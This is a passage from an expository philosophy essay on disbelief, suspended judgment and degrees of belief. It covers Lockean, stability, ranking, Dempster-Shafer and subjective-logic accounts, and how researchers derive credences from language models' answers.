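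The extreme view also makes disbelief permanent. Under the standard rule for learning, someone who finds out that e is true changes her credence in p to Cr(p given e), which is Cr(p and e) divided by Cr(e). If Cr(p) is 0, then Cr(p and e) is also 0, and so is the new credence. No evidence could then rationally move anyone out of disbelief, but people often have good reason to reconsider something they rejected.

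Known chances are another problem for the extreme view. According to a widely accepted principle from David Lewis, we should match our credences to the objective chances we know. On some formulations of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that a computer will fall through its desk in the next second. Anyone who takes these formulations seriously should have a credence slightly above 0 that it will, so on the extreme view she could not rationally disbelieve it. The view also makes all disbeliefs equally firm, even though credences were introduced largely to record differences in firmness.

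Jane Friedman attacked the extreme view on other grounds in 2013, arguing that rationality can require a credence of 0 in a claim on which a person may suspend judgment. In del Rio's reconstruction, the argument starts from the norm that someone with no evidence for or against an ordinary claim may suspend judgment on it. For example, a table you know nothing about could be 2 metres long, 2.01 metres or any of uncountably many other lengths, and exactly one of these is right. Your credences in them cannot add up to more than 1, so at most ten lengths can have a credence of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. All the lengths with a positive credence can therefore be put in a single endless list, but no such list can contain every possible length, so some lengths must have a credence of 0. You have no evidence for or against those lengths either, so you may suspend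 judgment on them, which means that suspension cannot always be a credence above 0.

Del Rio replies that the argument confuses two kinds of requirement. The first is that your credences be coherent with one another. This forces some length or other to have a credence of 0, but no particular length has to. You could have a credence of 0.3 that the table is 2 metres long, so long as you lowered other credences to compensate. The second is the norm about suspension, which concerns what your evidence allows, and your evidence allows a credence above 0 in any length you pick.

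Del Rio's other reply is that "no evidence" can mean two things. Philo has a ticket and no idea what it is for. Sophie knows that her ticket is one of uncountably many in a lottery with one winner. Neither has any evidence that favours their own ticket, but only Sophie should have a credence of 0 that her ticket will win. She is then as confident that it will lose as she could be of anything, so it is no longer obvious that she may suspend judgment.

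The reply about the two requirements seems enough to defeat the argument. The reply about Sophie raises a difficulty for the extreme view, because her lottery brings back the problem that the view was meant to solve. If she treats all the tickets alike, she has a credence of 0 in each one's winning and a credence of 1 that one of them will. On the extreme view, she then disbelieves, for each ticket, that it will win, but believes that some ticket will. Even a threshold of 1 therefore leaves the problem unsolved if lotteries can be infinite. Del Rio rejects the extreme view in any case, because of the drawbacks described above.

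### Why suspension is not a middle band

If low credence is disbelief and high credence is belief, suspending judgment should be having a credence in some middle range. Limiting that range to exactly 0.5 is plainly too strict. In a lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets, a ticket holder should have a credence slightly above 0.5 that she has won, but she should still suspend judgment.

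Friedman argues generally that wider bands fail too, and del Rio illustrates the argument with an urn. You know that every marble in it is red or blue, but nothing about how the marbles were chosen. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment on whether any given marble is blue, whether all of them are, and whether at least one is. Suppose there are four marbles, and you have an independent credence of 0.5 that each one is blue. Your credence that all four are blue is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, and your credence that at least one is blue is 0.9375. With t = 0.9, you disbelieve that they are all blue and believe that at least one is, although you have no evidence about their colours. The same problem arises for a wider band if there are more marbles. If you suspend judgment at credences as low as 0.0001, you still suspend judgment on whether all the marbles are blue when there are 13, but you disbelieve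 it when there are 14.

The calculation assumes that the colours are independent, which del Rio grants is not specified in the story. Someone who draws several blue marbles from a strange urn might well expect the next one to be blue. Their credence that all the marbles drawn are blue would then fall more slowly as the number of marbles grows, but it would still fall. If you regard every proportion of blue as equally likely, your credence that n marbles are all blue is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.2 for four marbles and 0.1 for nine.

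But the assumption matters more than these figures suggest. Nearly everyone would readily deny that a fair coin will land heads a thousand times in a row. Suspending judgment on whether a thousand marbles are all blue seems more reasonable, mainly because someone may have filled the urn from a box of blue marbles. That possibility means the colours are not independent, and a person who takes it seriously need not have a very low credence that the marbles are all blue. The argument is therefore most convincing for moderate numbers of marbles and ordinary thresholds, where the Lockean thesis gives the wrong answer on either calculation.

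Some philosophers represent a person's uncertainty by a range of credences instead of one number. Del Rio argues that the ranges would have to extend to 0 or 1 to allow suspension of judgment in every case like the urn. It is then hard to explain how someone can suspend judgment on both "all the marbles are blue" and "some of them are blue" while being more confident of the second, which most people would much rather bet on.

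Brössel and Eder keep precise credences but add a second level. Their agent has several strategies for getting from evidence to a credence, and she weights each by how reliable she thinks it is. Her overall credence is the weighted average of the results. If she trusts two strategies equally, and one gives 0.01 and the other 0.09, her credence is 0.05. Whether she disbelieves the claim or suspends judgment depends on both this credence and her attitude to it. Two people could therefore have the same credence of 0.05 in a claim while one disbelieves it and the other suspends judgment.

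Friedman explains suspension of judgment by a person's attitude to a question rather than by her credence. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that a person suspends judgment on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it. Inquiring here means having the question on one's agenda and being open to information that would help answer it. A detective who picks up objects at a crime scene is inquiring into who committed the crime, while a rubbish collector who picks up the same objects is not. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, compares suspension to curiosity, which a person can have all her life without trying to satisfy it.

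The later paper also revises Friedman's view of people who are interrupted while thinking about a question, such as the reader called away by a plumber. Friedman now holds that anyone wondering about a question is already suspending judgment on it. On this view, a person briefly checks that she understands the question and searches her memory for an answer before she starts wondering about it.

Raleigh objects that people can suspend judgment on questions they have no intention of answering. Many agnostics about God expect never to find out, and nobody can investigate whether the universe sprang into existence ten minutes ago, complete with false memories. Friedman allows that even mild interest in the answer is enough for suspension, but she places someone with no interest at all in the "null state", neither believing an answer nor suspending judgment. This fits indifferent people fairly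 well, but it is a strange description of someone who has thought hard about God, concluded that the question is unanswerable and lost interest.

On Raleigh's own account, suspending judgment on p involves believing that one cannot yet tell from one's evidence whether p is true. The person must also neither believe nor disbelieve p, and her belief about the evidence must be her reason for staying neutral. It is not enough for the belief to cause her neutrality in some other way, such as by giving her a headache that makes her forget the question. Dogs and small children presumably have no beliefs about their evidence, so on this account they do not suspend judgment. Raleigh thinks this is right, since we call a dog hesitant but not agnostic.

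Both accounts explain why the ticket holder suspends judgment despite her credence of 0.001. She is interested in the result and thinks that she cannot tell what it will be until the draw. But neither account defines disbelief. Raleigh uses the notion in defining suspension and assumes that disbelief is belief in the negation. On Friedman's view, a conflicted person can disbelieve a claim and suspend judgment on it at the same time. In *Rational requirements for suspended judgment*, Rosa finds strong objections both to the Lockean rules for agnostics and to the rules that the logic of belief supplies, but argues that some requirements follow from both. So we can give up the Lockean thesis and still keep some of its constraints on rational suspension.

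### Belief that survives new information

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps the connection between belief and high credence but adds a condition. The credence has to remain high when the person supposes certain other things to be true. In the version that brings in disbelief, the formula is:

**A person believes p if and only if Cr(p given q) > r for every claim q that she does not disbelieve and that has a credence above 0.**

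Here r is a threshold of at least 0.5, and disbelieving q means believing not-q. Clarke describes a closely related version in which q can be any claim with a high enough credence. The main formal result is that, under certain assumptions about the thresholds, beliefs are consistent and include all their logical consequences.

Disbelief determines which claims a belief is tested against. To believe p, a person's credence in p must stay high enough given any claim q that she doesn't disbelieve. If q could be any claim at all, it could be not-p. Cr(p given not-p) is always 0, so nobody could believe anything without being certain of it. A person who disbelieves not-p doesn't have to test p against it.

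Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.9 that the gardener did it, 0.07 that the cook did and 0.03 that the butler did. She believes that it was the gardener or the cook, leaves open which of those two did it, and disbelieves that it was the butler. Let r be 0.5. The hardest test for her belief is the supposition that it was the cook or the butler, which she does not disbelieve because it might have been the cook. Given that supposition, her credence that it was the gardener or the cook is 0.07/0.1, or 0.7. This is above r, so the belief passes.

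A bolder detective with the same credences could believe that it was the gardener and disbelieve that it was either of the others. Every claim she does not disbelieve must then be compatible with the gardener's guilt, and her credence in his guilt given any such claim is at least 0.9. The formula allows both detectives because it tests whether a person's beliefs and disbeliefs fit her credences, and more than one set can fit the same credences.

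In the lottery, the formula does not allow the holder to disbelieve that any particular ticket will win. Suppose she believes that ticket 1 will lose and leaves the others open. She does not disbelieve "ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win", and given that claim her credence that ticket 1 will lose drops from 0.999 to 0.5, which is not above r. If she also believes that ticket 2 will lose, the same problem arises with ticket 3, because given that one of the three will win, her credence that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is only a third. However many tickets she rejects, she has to leave at least one open, and given that either that ticket or one of the rejected ones will win, her credence that all the rejected ones will lose is at most 0.5.

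On this theory, disbelief depends on how a low credence compares with the credences in the alternatives. The detective can disbelieve that the butler is guilty, with a credence of 0.03, because the butler's guilt is much less likely than the gardener's. The ticket holder cannot disbelieve that ticket 1 will win, even with a credence of 0.001, because every other ticket is exactly as likely to win.

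The result also depends on how finely the person divides up the possibilities. The belief that her ticket will lose passes easily, at 0.999, if she considers only whether it will win or lose, but it fails if she considers each of the 1,000 tickets as a separate possible winner. A person can therefore lose a disbelief without gaining any evidence, because someone has asked a more detailed question. Defenders can reply that people do become less willing to write off a ticket when they think about all the others, but this dependence is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a person disbelieves regardless of how the question is worded.

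Leitgeb's theory has an awkward consequence for Riley, who according to Smart rejected the option that the red Corvette was the '65 without believing that it was not. Since the formula treats disbelief as belief in the negation, Riley's belief that the red car was the '67 would have to remain stable under the supposition that it was the '65, which it obviously does not. If disbelief were a separate act of rejection, his belief would not have to meet this requirement, and Smart could claim this as a use for the distinct attitude. But Leitgeb's theory describes ideal reasoners, who believe all the consequences of what they believe, and an ideal Riley would already believe that the red car was not the '65. Stability can also come in degrees, and researchers have tried to measure it in language models.

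### One kind of state or two

An underlying question in these disputes is whether beliefs and credences are the same kind of mental state. Clarke argues that credence is a generalisation of belief and compares it to a change in marriage law. In the comparison, a country that used to treat marriage as all or nothing introduces degrees of marriage, and taxes and inheritance rights vary with the degree. Full marriage still exists, as the highest degree. Clarke claims that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti did the same thing to belief in the 1920s and 1930s by letting the connection between belief and action come in degrees.

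Clarke holds that believing a claim is having a credence of 1 in it in a particular context. If disbelieving a claim is believing its negation, then disbelief is a credence of 0 in that context and not a further state. A credence of 0.05 is then suspended judgment rather than disbelief.

Dualists think that belief and credence are different states. In *A Defense of Belief-Credence Dualism*, Elizabeth Jackson argues that people have both, that neither is more fundamental, and that they serve different purposes. Staffel defends a type of dualism that distinguishes the states by what they do. Belief lets a person treat a claim as true, so that she reasons and acts on it and its negation is not currently a live option. Credence lets her treat claims as more or less likely. If Staffel has six tickets in a ten-ticket lottery and Clarke has four, she thinks he is less likely to win, but until the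 draw she treats neither "I will win" nor "Clarke will win" as true.

In this sense, disbelief differs from low credence. A driver who disbelieves that the bridge is closed plans her route across it without considering detours, while a driver with a credence of 0.05 that it is closed weighs the risk of having to turn back against the length of the detour. The second driver may choose the same route, but she still treats the closure as a possibility.

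Even if dualism is true, disbelief may just be belief in the negation. The first driver may just be treating it as true that the bridge is open, and Staffel mentions the question about disbelief without answering it. Some philosophers also think that only the traditional attitudes are fundamental. They could describe the second driver as believing that the bridge is probably open, which differs from rejecting the claim that it is closed.

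The two sides are closer than they appear. Staffel agrees that if degrees of belief are represented by numbers from 0 to 1, outright belief should be represented as a credence of 1 in a context, provided that a 1 does not always mean certainty. Disbelief would then be a credence of 0, which would sometimes mean only that a person is ignoring the possibility that the claim is true. Brössel and Eder object that philosophers who posit a special state of suspension have not shown that it explains people's behaviour better than familiar states do. Dualists face a similar demand about disbelief, and the example of the drivers shows how hard it is to meet. Suppose a passenger offers the first driver a bet at long odds that the bridge is closed, and she hesitates. Clarke can say that the bet has created a new context in which her credence is no longer 0, while Staffel can say that she now treats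 the claim as unlikely rather than false. On either description, asking her for a probability may end the disbelief that the question was meant to measure.

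## What a single probability leaves out

Two people can give a claim the same probability and react very differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben each draw balls from their own urn, one at a time, returning each ball before the next draw. Every ball is red or black, and at the start neither has any idea of the proportions. Ann makes eight draws, all black. Ben makes 998 draws, and 99 are red. Each now has a credence of 0.1 that the next ball from their urn will be red.

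A Beta distribution describes how someone in this position spreads her credence over the possible proportions of red balls. Its two parameters, α and β, work like counts of red and black balls, and the credence that the next ball will be red is α/(α + β). Someone who considers every proportion equally likely starts at Beta(1,1). Each red ball adds one to α and each black ball adds one to β, so Ann is at Beta(1,9) and Ben is at Beta(100,900). If the next five balls are all red, Ann moves to Beta(6,9), which gives a credence of 6/15, or 0.40. Ben moves to Beta(105,900), which gives about 0.104.

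The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes James Joyce's distinction between the balance of the evidence, which is how far it favours one side, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. Ann's evidence and Ben's support the same credence, but Ben's has far more weight. Ben is sure that about a tenth of the balls are red, but he may well regard the colour of the next one as open, so he does not necessarily reject the claim more firmly than Ann does.

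### Keeping support for and against apart

Dempster-Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a person leave part of her belief uncommitted. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls that he found the rules of probability convincing for objective chances but not for degrees of belief. He took literally the old idea that a person distributes her belief over the possibilities, and allowed her to assign some of it to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them.

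In a conference talk, Shafer illustrates this with a friend called Betty, who has a 0.9 probability of being reliable. Betty says that a limb has fallen on his car. Her report is true if she is reliable, but if she isn't, it is no evidence either way, since unreliable people are sometimes right. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that none did, leaving 0.1 uncommitted.

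In general, a person has a total "mass" of 1 to distribute over sets of possibilities. Her belief in a claim p, written Bel(p), is the total mass on p and on anything that entails it. Bel(p) and Bel(not-p) can add up to less than 1, and the shortfall measures her ignorance. The plausibility of p is 1 − Bel(not-p), which is all the mass that does not count against p. In Betty's case, belief and plausibility form the interval from 0.9 to 1. An ordinary probability function is the special case in which Bel(p) and Bel(not-p) always add up to 1.

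The theory also separates two ways of being undecided. Suppose one website says a restaurant is open tonight, another says it is closed, and each is independently reliable with probability 0.9. Dempster's rule for combining evidence multiplies the masses, discards the 0.81 for both sites being reliable because they contradict each other, and rescales the rest. Someone who reads both sites then has a belief of about 0.47 that the restaurant is open and 0.47 that it is closed, with 0.05 uncommitted. For a tourist who has just heard of the restaurant, these values are 0, 0 and 1. If both people had to bet and split the uncommitted part evenly, each would use a probability of 0.5. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) calls the tourist's lack of evidence vacuity and the conflict between the websites dissonance.

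A related approach replaces the single probability function with a set of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members may disagree. Every member gives heads a probability of 0.5 for a coin that extensive tests have shown to be fair. For a misshapen ancient coin, the members' probabilities may cover the whole range from 0 to 1. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) applies such sets to language models.

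The uncommitted mass can be zero even when a credence is shaky, as an example from Judea Pearl shows. A defective machine makes coins of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and the rest are fair. The probability that one of these coins will land heads is exactly 0.5. Because the chances are known precisely, Dempster-Shafer theory leaves nothing uncommitted. Yet most people would hesitate over that 0.5, and a single toss would change it drastically. They would regain their confidence if they learned that the coin's last two tosses were a tail and a head, since the coin must then be fair.

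Smets (2000) also warns that the name "Dempster-Shafer theory" covers several models that share the same mathematics. In Smets's version, people can leave some of their belief uncommitted, and they convert their beliefs into ordinary probabilities only when they have to bet.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, which Jøsang sets out in *Belief Calculus*, adds a base rate to this scheme. An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a, which is the probability the claim would have in the absence of evidence. The first three sum to 1. The probability is

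**P = b + a × u**

so the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts towards the claim. *Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (2021) calls the result the projected probability.

Suppose a factory buys parts from many suppliers, and about a tenth of all parts are faulty. The manager considers the claim that the next part from a certain supplier will be faulty. If the supplier is new, she has no evidence about it, so her opinion is (0, 0, 1) with a base rate of 0.1, and the projected probability is 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If she knows from a long record that the supplier's fault rate is exactly a tenth, her opinion is (0.1, 0.9, 0), and the projected probability is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0, which is also 0.1.

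The urn example translates exactly into these opinions. Given r observations for a claim and s against it, Jøsang sets b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2) and u = 2/(r + s + 2). Ann, with a base rate of 0.5, has the opinion (0, 0.8, 0.2), and Ben has (0.099, 0.899, 0.002). If the new supplier's first five parts are all faulty, the manager's opinion becomes (5/7, 0, 2/7) and her probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.74. Five faulty parts from the established supplier would not change her probability, because an uncertainty of 0 represents unlimited evidence.

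The word "disbelief" can mislead here. Jøsang takes the quantity from Shafer, who called it doubt, and renames it because "total disbelief" better describes being certain that a claim is false. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) treats d = 1 as falsehood and any opinion with b + d = 1 as an ordinary probability. Someone with one ticket in a fair lottery of 1,000 therefore has the opinion (0.001, 0.999, 0) about winning. Her disbelief is 0.999, although she may be waiting eagerly for the draw. Subjective logic can distinguish her from someone who knows nothing about the lottery, but not from someone who has ruled the claim out.

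### Ranking disbelief

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory handles the ticket holder better. It takes disbelief as the basic notion, as Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn explain in *Ranking Theory*. Each possibility has a rank (0, a positive whole number or infinity) that measures how strongly a person disbelieves it. A claim's rank is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. The ticket holder disbelieves a claim if its rank is above 0, believes it if she disbelieves its negation, and suspends judgment if the claim and its negation both have rank 0. Under the theory's rules, at least one of the two must have rank 0.

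Kern-Isberner and colleagues imagine someone who knows nothing about a creature called Tweetie but assumes that it is not a penguin. "Tweetie is a bird" and "Tweetie is not a bird" both have rank 0, so he suspends judgment on whether it is a bird. The least far-fetched way for Tweetie to be a penguin is to be a flightless one, which has rank 1, so he disbelieves that Tweetie is a penguin to degree 1. "Tweetie is a flying penguin" has rank 4. Subtracting the rank of "Tweetie is a penguin" from this gives 3, which is how strongly he would disbelieve that Tweetie flies if he learned that it was a penguin. He can therefore give up his disbelief that Tweetie is a penguin and still have a definite view about whether it flies. Under the standard rule for learning, someone who gave "Tweetie is a penguin" a credence of 0 could not do this.

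In the lottery, the claim that some ticket will win has rank 0, since the holder is certain of it. The claim that a particular ticket will win must then have rank 0 for at least one ticket, and for every ticket if she treats them all alike. She therefore suspends judgment about each ticket, however large the lottery is, and her beliefs stay consistent. The drawback is that a fair coin's landing heads also has rank 0, so ranks cannot represent that heads is 500 times as likely as her ticket winning.

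Ranks measure how hard a disbelief is to dislodge, which may not match how improbable the claim is. Franz Huber, in his proof that rational disbelief must follow the ranking rules, measures this resistance by how many independent, barely reliable sources would have to affirm a claim before a person stopped disbelieving it. An example from Julia Staffel, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia, shows that lower confidence can be harder to change. Someone who has drawn 19 black marbles and one red one from a jar is 0.95 confident that the last marble she draws will be black. Someone who has drawn a million marbles, 900,000 of them black, is only 0.90 confident, but her confidence would be much harder to change.

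Ranking theory defines degrees of belief in terms of disbelief, but this does not support Smart's view that rejection is an attitude of its own. Kern-Isberner and colleagues start from disbelief mainly because it makes the mathematics simpler. The theory treats claims as sets of possibilities, so disbelieving a claim and believing its negation are the same state by definition. One version of the theory gives each claim a single number, positive for belief, negative for disbelief and 0 for suspension. A single number can therefore record the difference between disbelief and suspension if it measures the right thing.

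### The reply from conditional credences

Defenders of ordinary probability can answer that this extra apparatus is unnecessary. Ann and Ben have the same credence that the next ball will be red, but Ann's credence that a ball will be red given that the previous five were red is 0.40, while Ben's is 0.104. These conditional credences are already part of their probability functions. One could also find the difference without mentioning new evidence, by asking how likely the next two balls are to both be red. Ann's answer should be about 0.018 and Ben's about 0.010.

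Pearl (2013) develops this reply in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, comparing an ordinary coin with one minted in a crooked gambler's basement. Suppose the second coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. A person is less sure of the second 0.5 because she can think of likely conditions that would change it, and the model she uses to calculate that 0.5 already includes those conditions. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues more generally that ordinary probabilities from a larger joint distribution can always replace probabilities of probabilities.

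On this view, the information is lost by asking for a single number, and credence itself is not at fault. That seems right about Ann and Ben, but Pearl's own examples show that measuring confidence takes more than conditional probabilities. If a hidden bell will ring whenever a coin lands heads, hearing it would move a person's credence in heads from 0.5 to 1, but knowing about the bell does not make her less sure of the 0.5 beforehand. Pearl therefore counts only causes of the event and causes of what the person has observed as relevant conditions. As a result, two models with the same joint probabilities but different causal arrows can give different degrees of confidence.

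Pearl discusses an example from David Spiegelhalter in which a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of stomach cancer, based only on how common it is among patients there. After many questions the figure may still be 10%, but the doctor is now more willing to act on it. Pearl argues that her confidence depends on how many different explanations of the patient's condition remain open, not on whether further questions would change the figure. If a patient refuses to answer anything, no question would change the doctor's 10%, but she is no surer of it because every explanation remains open.

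One probability is enough to decide a single bet at stated odds. Suppose a ticket costs 15 cents and pays a dollar if the next ball is red. Ann and Ben both have credence 0.1 in red, so the ticket is worth 10 cents to each of them and both should decline. But if they can watch one more draw before deciding, watching could help Ann. If that ball is red, her credence rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the ticket becomes worth buying. Ben's credence would rise only to about 0.101, so he should decline either way and gains nothing by watching.

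This assumes that people should judge a bet by its expected value. Someone who does so will find at least one side of any bet acceptable, even on the ancient coin. Many apparently reasonable people would refuse both sides, which a probability of 0.5 doesn't show.

### Claims with no credence

Pearl's reply presupposes that the person has a credence in the claim. Pearl notes that traditional probability theory assigns probabilities only to claims that one could in principle check. No probability function can represent Smart's character Hank, who rejects both "Brita was brave" and its negation, because the two credences must add up to 1. Dempster-Shafer theory cannot represent him either, because its uncommitted mass means that the evidence does not show which of the two is true, whereas Hank thinks that neither is. Ranking theory explicitly rules out disbelieving both.

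Claims that nobody has considered raise a different problem. Probability functions and belief functions both cover a list of possibilities. Shafer points out that if the evidence in a burglary suggests an inside job, Sherlock Holmes needs a list that distinguishes insiders from outsiders. Without that distinction, "an insider did it" has no probability, not even 0. Fioretti (2023), in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice*, argues that an extended version of Dempster-Shafer theory can express the fear that something one cannot imagine may happen. But that fear is a doubt about the whole list, so it gives Holmes no attitude to the particular claim he has overlooked.

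Some philosophers think credences are missing much more often than this. Shafer cites Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that some claims might have no numerical probability of any kind. Terence Horgan goes further and says there is typically no such psychological state as a person's credence in a claim. People can nearly always name a figure when asked, but they may have made it up on the spot. A language model can likewise produce a probability that Veldrasund is in Norway, but the figure alone does not show that the model had any view about this.

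### Choosing what to record

Even a person with a complete probability function could not report it. For 20 separate yes-or-no claims, there are over a million combinations of true and false, each with its own probability. A researcher has to choose which probabilities to ask for, depending on what the answer is for.

| Purpose | What to record |
|---|---|
| Deciding on one bet at stated odds | One probability |
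| Predicting how new evidence will change an answer | The probability now, and the probability given that evidence |
| Telling evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence | A pair: support for the claim and support against it |
| Checking whether a decision is sound on every probability the evidence allows | An interval |
| Finding out whether someone rejects a claim | A category: believes, disbelieves, suspends judgment or has no attitude |

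A pair of numbers, one for a claim and one for its negation, is useful only if the question makes clear that it asks about support. If a model gives 0.1 for the claim and 0.3 for its negation, the numbers are inconsistent as probabilities because they don't sum to 1, but as measures of how strongly the evidence supports each side, they may just leave 0.6 uncommitted. People can report support in this way. In *The application of Dempster-Shafer theory demonstrated with justification provided by legal evidence* (Curley, 2007), subjects used a belief function to judge sets of one to three pieces of evidence in hypothetical legal cases, where justifying a conclusion matters.

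For a single claim, the two numbers for support for and against it contain the same information as the interval from belief to plausibility. For example, support of 0.1 for a claim and 0.3 against it gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.7. The interval is more convenient for decisions. A doctor who would order a test at any risk above 5% can order it if her interval runs from 8% to 30%, without choosing a single probability.

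A separate question should ask which of the four attitudes a respondent has, because a lottery ticket holder and someone who has ruled a claim out may both report a probability of 0.001. Refusals need their own code, since a person or model that declines to answer may have any of the four attitudes. It also helps to ask what evidence would change the answer, because the category does not show how firm a disbelief is.

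## Deriving a probability from a model's answers

When researchers report that a language model is 80% confident in a claim, they have usually taken that figure from a percentage in the model's reply, from the probabilities of its possible replies, or from how often an answer appears over many runs. These methods measure different things, so they can give different figures for the same model and claim.

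A stated percentage is generated text, so it measures what the model writes when asked for a probability. Stated percentages also tend to be coarse. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) collected 960 stated probabilities from the open model Qwen3.8-27B and found only eight distinct values, with 0.95 and 0.05 making up 70% of the total.

The probability that a model's reply begins with the token "yes" may be far from the model's confidence in the claim. Suppose a model treats a bent coin as 40% likely to land heads. If asked whether the coin will land heads, the model may reliably answer "no" because tails is more likely, and its probability of "yes" is then close to 0. Yet it may be almost certain to write "40%" if asked for a percentage. A very low probability of "yes" can therefore come from a model that only slightly favours the negation.

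If a model answers in a single word, counting its answers over many runs adds little to reading the token probabilities directly. With plain random sampling, the answer frequencies approach those probabilities, so counting is a slower way to measure them. If the model reasons before it answers, the count also reflects how much its reasoning varies between runs.

Temperature distorts the count because the software divides the model's raw scores by it before turning them into probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.8 and "no" has 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" rises to about 0.94 at 0.5 and falls to about 0.67 at 2. The top-p setting keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, and a low total makes nearly all the answers identical. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and no top-p cut-off as neutral settings.

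One can also combine stated figures with token probabilities. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) gives an example in which a model has an 80% chance of writing 95, an 18% chance of writing 90 and small chances of writing a few other numbers. The weighted average is about 94, and it does not depend on which number the model happens to write.

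### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose the Minimal Assent Connection, a way of turning token probabilities into a credence. They start from the probability that a model replies "yes" to "Is it the case that p?" This figure is too low, because the model can also assent with "yeah", "indeed" or "I couldn't agree more". They want a definition that applies to any model without changing it or its prompt, so instead of instructing the model to answer only "yes" or "no", they add up the probabilities of all assenting replies and call the total as(p). The total for dissenting replies, such as "no" and "never", is ds(p).

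The two totals usually add up to less than 1, because some replies neither assent nor dissent. For example, the model may reply that as an AI it cannot address such issues. Suppose it gives that reply 90% of the time and "yes" the other 10%. If its credence were as(p), it would be 0.1, although the model never denies the claim. Hofweber and colleagues avoid this by leaving out replies that avoid the question and comparing assent only with dissent:

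**cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))**

The evasive model now has a credence of 0.1/0.1, or 1.

The drawback is that models with very different answers can get the same score. Suppose one model has as(p) = 0.20 and ds(p) = 0.80, so its credence is 0.20/1.00, or 0.2. Another has as(p) = 0.02 and ds(p) = 0.08, and gives all other replies a probability of 0.90. Its credence is 0.02/0.10, which is also 0.2. Over a hundred trials, the first model would deny the claim about 80 times, while the second would deny it about 8 times and give no verdict about 90 times.

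Discarding those 90 replies is reasonable if they are all refusals to discuss the topic, since refusals reveal nothing about the claim. But if they are all "I'm not sure", discarding them removes the best available evidence that the model suspends judgment.

Hofweber and colleagues leave out comments on certainty for a separate reason. They want to check whether a model's expressions of certainty match its credence, and they could not do so if those expressions helped determine the credence. They suggest treating "I am quite sure that p" as an assent to p followed by a comment, and counting only the assent. This works for that sentence, but "I am not sure whether p" contains no assent or dissent to count.

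Keeling and Street object to leaving out such replies, but they also explain why including them is hard. If a model has a 70% probability of replying "yes" and a 12% probability of replying "probably", there is no obvious rule for combining how likely each reply is and how much confidence it expresses into one number. A researcher who wants to find disbelief can avoid the problem by reporting as(p), ds(p) and the remainder separately, and sorting the remainder into refusals and expressions of doubt.

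The remainder is often small because researchers ask for one-word answers. Li and colleagues told Qwen3.8-27B to reply "yes" or "no", and these two words together typically received about 97% of the probability. This shows that the instruction worked, but it also means that a model that would otherwise have expressed doubt has to answer "yes" or "no".

The definition covers only what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, so it would give a lying model credences that match its lies. They also do not require as(not-p) to equal ds(p). They think a rational believer should affirm not-p as strongly as it denies p, but that a believer that fails to do so still has credences.

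This choice is useful for studying disbelief, because requiring the two to match would remove any difference between denying a claim and affirming its negation. But the final ratio can still hide such a difference. For example, the model with as(p) = 0.02 and ds(p) = 0.08 might have as(not-p) = 0.64 and ds(not-p) = 0.16. Its credences would then be 0.2 in the claim and 0.8 in the negation, which sum to one as they should, but it would be eight times as likely to affirm the negation as to deny the claim.

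### Asking about a claim and its exact opposite

The standard check on these figures is to ask the model about a claim and its negation, and see whether the two probabilities sum to one. If q0 is the probability reported for the claim and q1 the probability reported for its negation, the complement discrepancy is q0 + q1 − 1. Reports of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0, reports of 0.7 and 0.6 give +0.3, and reports of 0.2 and 0.2 give −0.6. Positive and negative values cancel in an average, so researchers usually also report the average absolute discrepancy.

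Hofweber and colleagues think that only some models ought to have coherent credences. They see no reason to expect coherence from a model that has only learned to predict text, because the sources it learned from contradict one another. For a model trained to be truthful, they appeal to an argument by James Joyce that uses the Brier score. This score adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower scores mean greater accuracy. A credence of 0.6 in both p and not-p scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever of them is true, while a credence of 0.5 in each scores 0.50. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts are.

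Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, ran the paired test on Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, three open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They were interested in simulations of public opinion, where each simulated person sees their own previous probability for a claim and their neighbours' probabilities, then reports a new one. They paired each prompt with one that replaced the claim with its opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. For example, a person who was 25% sure that a token was red became one who was 75% sure that it was blue, and a neighbour's probability of 0.8 became 0.2. The two prompts contain the same information, so the two new probabilities should sum to one.

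Imel and Qi first took 2,304 states from a running simulation with Qwen. The paired reports summed to 1.18 on average. When they put the official source about the claim back into the prompt, the average sum fell to 0.89, so the error changed from too high to too low.

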